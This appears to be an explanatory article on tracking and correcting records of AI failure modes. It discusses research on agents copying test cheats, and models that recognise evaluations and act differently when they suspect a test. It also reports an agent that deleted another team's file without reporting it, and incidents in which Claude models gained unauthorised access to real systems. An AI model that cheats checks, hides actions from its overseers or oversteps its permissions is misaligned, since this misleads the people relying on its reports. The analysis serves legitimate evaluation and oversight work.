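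Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A developer can't assume the same of every Claude model or every test. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Having a reviewer reject cheats may not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. This suggests that agents can learn a working method from the record even when the cheat is labelled as rejected. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore help, but Vaid didn't test this.

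Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the software had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran the same model. The percentages therefore do not reliably predict cheating in other kinds of work, but they are good evidence that an entry should state how many agents took part in a test and what they could see of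 one another's work.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 6% of the rest. The measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%. If the model hardly ever suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there will be about 6%, twice the measured rate.

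A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and developers can count these remarks. But a model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, therefore includes a section that uses the model's internal activity to study "unverbalized" evaluation awareness. The section also covers what happens when researchers inhibit the internal patterns that represent this awareness. If misbehaviour then becomes more common, the original result was probably too favourable. A related analysis examines training transcripts for signs that the model was aware of being graded but did not mention it.

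This correction could change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the test, because the internal patterns it inhibits may also be involved in other things, such as caution about strange requests. Testers can check for this by disturbing unrelated patterns by the same amount and comparing the results. They can't correct for awareness that they fail to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

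Developers can instead make their tests harder to distinguish from real use, as OpenAI did by continuing real ChatGPT conversations. This is more difficult when testing agents, because testers also have to provide realistic files, tools and responses.

The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises part of the Risk Report's reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". A clean test result is some evidence, but its strength depends on the chance that the tests would have caught the problem. If that chance is 90%, a clean result reduces the odds of hidden misbehaviour to a tenth. If there is also an 80% chance that the model recognises the tests and behaves well throughout them, the chance of catching the problem falls to 18%, and a clean result reduces the odds by less than a fifth.

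A model that believes it is in a test won't necessarily behave better. It may take risks that it would otherwise avoid, because it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

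### Gray Swan's record of cheating

Most of the published evidence on how often models cheat comes from their own developers. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched an outside record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results and describes one scenario. An agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

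| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This table shows integrators that the exact version matters. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Small differences are less informative, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

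An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the failures occur. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would one that cheated 4% of the time in each. An integrator could work around the first model's problem by avoiding one kind of task. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also publishes results for each of the 11 test environments, which would help distinguish the two.

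Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% here and 0% in Vaid's experiments. Both results can be right, because Vaid counted only attempts to pass a faulty programming test, while Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action that goes outside the scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to search the transcripts and treats the results as lower bounds because that model may miss cases. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of cheating and the method of detection.

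Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model really cheated in a particular run. The company pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Which changes should void an entry?

Retesting everything after every change would be safest, but few companies could afford it. They can decide in advance which changes void which entries. Casewright's invented list might look like this:

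| Change | Entries it voids | First test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of Harrow 3 | All | The 600-request citation test and the leak test |
| Further training of the model | All, including those on unrelated subjects | The same |
| New system prompt | All that involve the model's choices, such as when to decline | A random 200 requests with the old and new prompts |
| New search tool or case archive | Those on citations and summaries | Requests whose correct answer has recently changed |
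| New permission, such as sending email | Those that rely on the assistant being unable to do it | Attempts to misuse the permission |
| Assistants can read one another's work | All rates measured on a single assistant | The same requests, with a planted error in the shared work |
| New customers or languages | Rates stay true for the old requests but don't apply to the new ones | A random sample of the new requests |
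| A court or legislature changes the rules | Those whose definition of failure depends on the rule | Old answers, marked by the new standard |

The last two changes can happen without anyone at Casewright changing the software, so they wouldn't appear in a log of software updates. A supplier may also alter a model or a tool without notice. Pan and colleagues suggest watching for errors on "sentinel" cases, a fixed set of requests that a developer runs regularly.

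Suppose Casewright runs 200 such requests every week and normally about 12 of them (6%) fail. If it investigates whenever 20 or more fail, it will have about one false alarm a year. If the true failure rate doubles to 12%, it has about an 84% chance of noticing in any given week. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but waste more time on false alarms. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method according to how much harm late detection and false alarms would each do. Sentinel requests can't reveal a change in what customers ask, so the company also needs to keep sampling real requests.

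### How a failure report becomes a repair

Reliability engineers manage repairs with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which tracks each failure from the first report until someone has shown that the repair works. Suppose that in November 2026 a customer finds a nonexistent case in one of Casewright's answers, although the citation lookup was on. The company could handle the report as follows:

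1. The customer presses a button that saves the request, the answer, the time and the full configuration.
2. A law librarian confirms that the case doesn't exist. An engineer runs the request 20 more times, and the fault recurs in five of them. A single rerun could have been misleading, since at that rate three out of four would look fine.
3. Casewright rates the failure as critical and displays a notice telling users to check every citation by hand until further notice.
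4. Engineers look for the cause by changing one part of the configuration at a time. The fault disappears when they restore the previous version of the lookup tool. The new version treats a search that runs out of time as a match.
5. One engineer takes responsibility for the repair, with a deadline. The tool now blocks any citation that it can't confirm.
6. The team repeats the customer's request, the original 600-request test and the tests for related entries. The last of these matter because the repaired tool may now block too many real cases.
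7. Staff update the entry's configuration, rate and date, remove the notice and close the report. They reopen it if the fault returns.

For a language model, the repair in the fifth step might be more training, a new system prompt or narrower permissions. Any of these also changes the configuration, so it can invalidate other entries.

A developer checking whether a repair worked in actual use should compare failure rates, not counts, because usage may have changed too. Failures also tend to cluster, which can make ordinary variation look like progress. When Pan and colleagues analysed Waymo's self-driving tests, the rate at which cars left autonomous mode seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. After allowing for this extra variation, the researchers could no longer distinguish Waymo's decline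 from no change, though they could still detect declines at two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI.

### Corrections to Anthropic's documents

A description may also need correcting when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic published its Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. It removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview because the words came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. The correction log lists the affected sections but not the earlier findings, so someone who had relied on them would need an old copy to see what had changed.

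Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that its adversarial tests had covered only one key component of a monitoring system. The correction did not change the test results, but it matters to anyone judging the company's safeguards because the tests covered less than readers might have thought.

Anthropic also changed its overall assessment. In April it rated the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote that its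 arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but it raised the rating because of uncertainty.

That explanation is reasonable, because the kinds of behaviour involved were not new. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems that Anthropic had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents showed that these known failure modes could affect real systems when a test was badly configured. A failure-mode entry would therefore need a revised severity, but its description of the behaviour could stay largely the same. The models were running without the safeguards in the released products, so the incidents are weak evidence about how often customers would see such behaviour.

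An entry may also need revising long after the event, as the incidents show. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. In August, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. That incident happened in January, three months before the "very low" rating.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough, because a method that catches 70% of such incidents would still find all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The search's designers also knew beforehand what those four incidents looked like.

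### Reports from outsiders

Anthropic came across the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Outsiders can also find failures directly, but they need somewhere to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three measures based on computer security practice. Outsiders would use a standard form to report flaws. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would then pass each report to everyone affected.

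The third proposal matters because many products may use the same model. If a Casewright customer discovers a fault in Harrow 3, the developer of Harrow 3 and the other companies that build on the model need to know. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer first and allows time for a repair before publishing. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for invented citations, because users can protect themselves as soon as they know about the problem.

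Incident databases collect reports that have already become public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, taken from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports and rated 3.4% as severe and 40.7% as negligible, but nobody has verified the events. These shares depend on what people choose to post, but the reports can suggest failure modes that a developer hasn't tested.

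*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more selective catalogue of 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its limits and was in some way deceptive. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all, because no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in any catalogue.

Some entries in these databases aren't events. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news about the Risk Report. Anyone counting entries as incidents would therefore count a company's reassessment of risk as an incident.

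Evaluators with access to a laboratory's internal information can check claims that other outsiders can't, but they have to accept limits on what they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

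In mid-October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would broaden access, with six METR staff having access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

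METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it reviewed was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this disagreement even though Anthropic had a right to redact. Readers can know when a conclusion rests on redacted evidence, but they still can't check that conclusion. These reviews also concern catastrophic risks, so Casewright can't rely on them to find out whether a new version of its model invents more court cases.
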